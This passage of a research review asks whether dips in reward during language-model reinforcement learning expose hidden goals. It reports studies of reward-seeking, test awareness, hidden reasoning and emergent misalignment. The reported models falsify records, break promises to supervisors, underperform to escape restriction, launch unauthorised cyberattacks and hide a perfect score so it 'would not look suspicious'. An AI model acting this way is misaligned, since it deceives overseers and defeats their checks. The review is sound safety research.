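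None of these experiments tested whether a drop in reward can bring back an older strategy. An agent that once shuffled and later learned to run might shuffle again after a bad update. Researchers could check this by comparing the actions of the failing policy and of earlier checkpoints from the same run in the states just before a failure. Checkpoints of similar skill from other runs would serve as a control, because two weak policies may make the same mistake without sharing any training history.

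## Reinforcement learning on language models, read from saved checkpoints

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to make a language model better at tasks such as coding and mathematics. The reward comes from a grader, which may be another model or a program that runs tests. Language models often reason in writing before they act, so researchers can see more of what the models are aiming at than they could with simulated robots. Several teams have compared checkpoints from different stages of training, and in most cases the later ones paid more attention to the grader. None of these teams was investigating a fall in reward.

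### Why reward curves fall

Average reward can fall while the model stays the same, because the mix of training problems can change. Suppose a model solves 90 percent of easy problems and 30 percent of hard ones. If the share of easy problems drops from 80 to 50 percent, the average reward drops from 0.78 to 0.60.

Fixing a flawed grader has a similar effect. Models often learn to score well without doing the task, a behavior called reward hacking. *Misalignment Patterns and RL Failure Modes in Frontier LLMs* reproduces a graph by Baker and colleagues (2025) from a coding run in which detected hacks spiked twice. Each spike came from a hack that the model discovered and people then patched. After a patch, attempts that use the hack earn nothing, so reward would fall just as the hacking was ending.

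A real collapse can come from the software. Developers usually generate answers with one program, built for speed, and calculate updates with another. Both use the same weights, but they round differently, so they give slightly different probabilities for the same token. An exact correction multiplies together the ratios of the two probabilities for every token in an answer. If the log-probabilities differ by 0.001 per token, always in the same direction, the product over 10,000 tokens is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Random differences partly cancel, but at a typical size of 0.01 per token they still change the product by a factor of about 2.7. A few answers can then dominate the update and damage the model, which then generates the next batch of answers. Such a collapse has nothing to do with the model's goals, so there is no particular reason to expect it to reveal them.

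The ups and downs also seem unnecessary for most of what the model gains. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* studied 13 models and 10 algorithms and found that the main part of the weight change grows linearly through training. Extrapolating from a short early stretch kept more than 96 percent of the reasoning performance without going through the rest of the run, including its dips. Two models with the same ability may still have different motives, which the extrapolation doesn't test.

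### Changing what a checkpoint believes about its grader

A model that wants the grader's approval and a model that wants to help the user behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the user wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, told them apart by teaching models that the two want different things. They used four checkpoints, from early to late, of a reinforcement-learning run that was part of training OpenAI's o3. The run was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. For each comparison they did the following:

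1. They generated thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, describing a world in which the grader prefers one coding style (single quotes, say) and users prefer the opposite.
2. They trained a copy of the checkpoint on these documents. The documents described only what each party likes and never how AI models respond, so the copy had no behaviour to imitate.
3. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
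4. They gave both copies the same coding tasks and compared their styles.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been easier, but a capable model might recognise this as a test. The documents also have to say that the grader and users want different things, because a model that learns only that the grader likes single quotes may conclude that users like them too, and use them to be helpful.

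If p is the rate of single quotes when the grader prefers them and q the rate when users do, the result is

gap = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q))

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues made 36 trained copies of each checkpoint, covering three style choices and every pairing of four parties. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoint in all three pairings that included the grader. The gaps in the other pairings changed much less. The rise was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

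They then replaced coding style with honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it can finish the task only by breaking the promise. An early checkpoint broke it 40 percent of the time if the documents had taught it that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24 percent if they had taught it that the grader rewards honesty. For the late checkpoint, the figures were 87 and 9 percent. By the formula above, the gap grew from about 0.75 to 4.2. A second test, on falsifying records, showed the same pattern.

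The early checkpoint already broke the promise well over 40 percent of the time, before it had learned from any of these documents. Training mainly changed what this dishonesty depended on, rather than making an honest model dishonest.

Højmark and colleagues first tested the method on models they had trained to please one particular party, and it usually identified that party. The trend might also arise because later checkpoints absorb the documents better, or because they reason for longer and so recall the documents more often. The researchers examined both explanations and concluded that neither accounts for the trend.

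The effect did not replicate when vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the experiment on Olmo 3, an open language model with public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The size of the effect also varies, even between models trained to cheat. Training on reward hacking raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

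A model can also side with the grader without having a hidden goal. It may want approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, and the method can't distinguish these motives. Only the second resembles that of Carlsmith's schemer. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible and carry different risks.

### Reasoning about oversight in the same run

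The written reasoning of the o3 checkpoints also changed during this run. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined it in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about grading or monitoring outside the scenario the model has been given, such as wondering whether hidden tests will run after it submits its code.

On alignment tests, the share of attempts in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although the run contained no alignment training. On capability tests, that share stayed at zero. Metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of test. On the record-falsification test, it increased while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise.

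Incentives also mattered. In one test, the model learns that scoring above a threshold will block its deployment, which gives it a reason to underperform. Several measures of its awareness of being tested rose over training in this version, but not in a version where a low score would block deployment.

By contrast, in a test of conduct where the model can give a safety board a falsified copy of its earlier answers, the rate of misaligned actions started high, rose and fell during training, and ended about where it began. Testing the first checkpoint alone would have revealed the problem. The researchers also found no sign that the model had taken on a villainous persona, and successful reward hacking stayed very rare in the training environments over this part of the run.

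A model's reasoning gets harder to read as training goes on. Later checkpoints used ordinary words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be judging them, which took extensive manual review to notice. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) proves that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers allows a model's written reasoning to drift without limit from normal language, whereas supervised fine-tuning doesn't. In Koller's experiments, the drift appeared when the model had to learn reasoning that its base version couldn't already produce. Koller also proves that limiting the drift limits the expected reward. If people can understand a model's motives only by reading its reasoning, they may be more likely to understand them at early checkpoints, whether reward is rising or falling.

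### How a trait spreads

Reinforcement learning can make a trait more common even if nobody rewards it. Suppose a model mentions its grader in 10 percent of its attempts and succeeds in 70 percent of those, compared with 50 percent of the rest. The overall success rate is 52 percent. If an update reweights attempts in proportion to their reward, the trait's new share is 0.07/0.52, or 13.5 percent. In general, for an update of this kind,

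change in the trait's share = Cov(reward, trait) / average reward

This is a simple form of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Here the covariance is 0.018, and dividing it by 0.52 gives the increase of 3.5 percentage points. After ten such updates, the trait appears in 76 percent of attempts and the success rate has risen to 65 percent. If the trait had lowered the chance of success, it would have become rarer.

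*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests the equation first on a policy with few possible actions, where every term can be calculated exactly, and then on small language models. In the simple policy, reward depended only on a hidden quality of each action. Traits became more common if they happened to correlate with high quality and less common if they correlated with low quality.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues from four organisations, develops a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to develop the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and that enough variety lets reward-seeking reasoning dominate by the end of training, however rare it was at the start.

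Simple arithmetic shows why training in a variety of environments would favor general reward-seeking over habits that each work in only one. Suppose training has 40 rounds, split evenly among the environments, and each round doubles the weight of any strategy that earns reward in it. Reward-seeking works everywhere but starts out a million times rarer than each habit. With one environment, both double 40 times, and reward-seeking stays a million times rarer. With two, each habit doubles only 20 times, so reward-seeking catches up. With four, reward-seeking ends up about a thousand times more common than each habit.

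Carlsmith suggested that scheming could start by chance and grow in much the same way. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates a related effect, in which one strategy's early lead grows. An early setback that changed which strategy was ahead might therefore change the outcome, but so could luck in the first batches.

The equation also suggests that when a trait spreads because it is correlated with success, average reward tends to rise at the same time. A change in the task mix can break that correlation, and reward might then dip as the trait declines.

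### Misalignment that follows reward hacking or overtraining

Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, on misalignment arising from reward hacking, as evidence that training on open cheating makes models misbehave on unrelated prompts. They also cite it for a partial remedy, inoculation prompting, which reduces the mismatch between the instructions and the behavior that training rewards.

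Researchers including MacDiarmid later compared a model before and after such training. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues describe "Hacker-Opus", a version of Claude that learned to reward hack. The checkpoint they started from never carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. They consider this good reason to suspect that reward hacking caused the misalignment behind a series of real incidents with Anthropic's models.

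Training on fixed examples can also produce broad misalignment, and in this case researchers have tracked it across checkpoints. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the result in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. Only two of the 12, both with more than 200 billion weights, became consistently misaligned across two random seeds. When asked to complete a sentence about being betrayed by a trusted person, one model described confronting the person with a gun after training on insecure code, but wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code.

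Training lasted about 40 steps. In the largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment was undetectable at step 8 but grew sharply after that. By step 8, the model had learned 93 percent of the insecure-code skill in one run and all of it in the other. The average over the seven runs that became misaligned was also 93 percent. Stopping early therefore usually avoids the misalignment while keeping most of the skill. However, a weaker tendency may have been present earlier, because misalignment counted as undetectable if the difference from the model trained on secure code was not statistically significant.

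A developer who watched only the task score would have seen rapid progress followed by a plateau. The misalignment appeared near the plateau, and a test on unrelated questions detected it. The result shows that a model can become misaligned while its training performance is still improving slightly, but it isn't evidence of how reward behaves in reinforcement learning, because the model was trained with supervised fine-tuning.

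### Earlier snapshots and released models

The version of a model that people use has usually had further training for safety, so an earlier snapshot may behave worse. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the late o3 checkpoint with the released model:

| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
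| Falsifying records | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Underperforming to avoid a restriction | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | – | – |

The released model behaved far better than the earlier snapshot on the first test but worse on the second. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that a model can get through alignment training by slightly adjusting its idea of what each environment rewards, which may be easier than adopting the intended motives. They can't yet tell whether the model improved on the first test because its motives were better or because it had stopped writing down its metagaming.

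Højmark and colleagues summarise similar observations from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on the model's tests and risks. Early snapshots of the model speculated about what a grader would probably check and adjusted their answers to suit. An analysis of the model's internal activity also found signs of reasoning about a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one.

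Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same weights, reports that grader awareness increases during training and is lower in deployment. Most of its other results come from the final snapshots, so they can't show when a behaviour began.

Misconduct can also appear very early in training. *Misalignment Patterns and RL Failure Modes in Frontier LLMs* describes how the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 gamed the rules on answer format while they were still imperfect, sometimes writing a placeholder such as "thinking process here" where its reasoning should have been.

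### Was reward rising at the time?

Few of these studies compare behaviour with a reward curve, so the direction of reward often has to be inferred from how training works.

| Case | What appeared | Reward or task score at the time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 run | More siding with the grader, more metagaming | Probably higher at later checkpoints | Training selected for reward throughout |
| Hacker-Opus | Unauthorised cyberattacks | Probably rising | A hack spreads because it earns reward |
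| DeepSeek-R1, early | Gaming of format rules | Probably rising | Same reason |
| Insecure-code models | Malicious answers to unrelated questions | Close to its maximum | Schreiber and Goldstein measured it |
| Claude Opus 4.8, early snapshots | Guessing what the grader checks | Unknown | – |

A fall in reward didn't lead researchers to the behaviour in any of these cases. But this is weaker evidence against dips being informative than it looks, because if reward rises for most of a run, most checkpoints come from a rising stretch. Suppose dips take up a tenth of a run and someone picks four checkpoints at random. All four will miss the dips about two times in three. The cases show that researchers can find bad motives or conduct without a dip, but leave open whether a dip would have shown more.

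The best candidate for a counterexample is a fall in reward that researchers caused themselves. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic located an internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5 and suppressed it during training tasks. The model's behaviour changed and its reward fell. The researchers thereby learned that part of the reward depended on the model thinking about the grader, which normal performance had concealed. But they had to find the representation first, and an ordinary dip in the reward curve would not have helped them locate it.

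If the fluctuating misconduct in the o3 run was worst when reward was lowest, that would also support the idea that setbacks expose something about the model. Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't compare misconduct with reward, and with so few checkpoints the fluctuation may be mostly noise.

### Models that recognise a test

A serious objection to relying on checkpoint tests is that a model could recognize them and behave well at every checkpoint. A dip might then be the only time its concealment is clumsy enough to notice.

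Evidence supports the first half of this objection. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations seem largely to distinguish tests from real use, although this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far. Højmark and colleagues also give examples of models that recognised simpler tests of reward-seeking, which state the grader's preference openly. One reasoned that it should follow the users' preference because graders would reward that, and another treated the grader's preference as a trap. They designed their own method, which teaches the preference through documents, to avoid this problem, and they found no clear instance of a model doubting what the documents had taught it. A reader of *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, a post about the study, asked whether the method works partly because no developer yet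 uses it in training, so models haven't learned to distrust such documents.

In its assessment of the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic said that its audits before release had not warned of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a wrongly set up hacking exercise that the model can't solve without going beyond what it is allowed to do. The earlier audits may not have included the right situation, so their failure doesn't prove that the model was hiding anything. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that such assessments miss reasoning that never appears in the text and underestimate how often models recognise a test. It also points out that the evaluators come largely from the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

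The second half has much less support. As with loss spikes, the cause of the dip would have to damage the concealment but leave the goal intact. A harder task mix or a patched grader doesn't damage the model. A mismatch between two programs does, but there is no reason to expect it to damage only the reasoning that keeps the model well behaved. The collapse of the simulated robots after one update showed that their skill was fragile, but it didn't reveal a second goal.

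Concealment may well go through a clumsy period, but the evidence links that period more to the stage of training than to reward. The o3 checkpoints wrote openly about pleasing graders, and early snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 did something similar. Højmark and colleagues also mention a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This concealment was visible because the model wrote down its reason. The lower score was part of the deception, so a drop in performance can be a deliberate attempt to avoid attention.

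Researchers could test the objection by giving a model a known goal to conceal, continuing its training with reinforcement learning, and saving copies during every dip in reward and shortly before and after. Some dips should come from harder tasks and others from deliberately faulty updates. If the copies from the dips revealed the goal in honeypot tests more often than the other copies did, setbacks would be worth monitoring for signs of hidden goals. The comparison would work only if the model hid its goal well the rest of the time, since otherwise the tests would expose it at any checkpoint.
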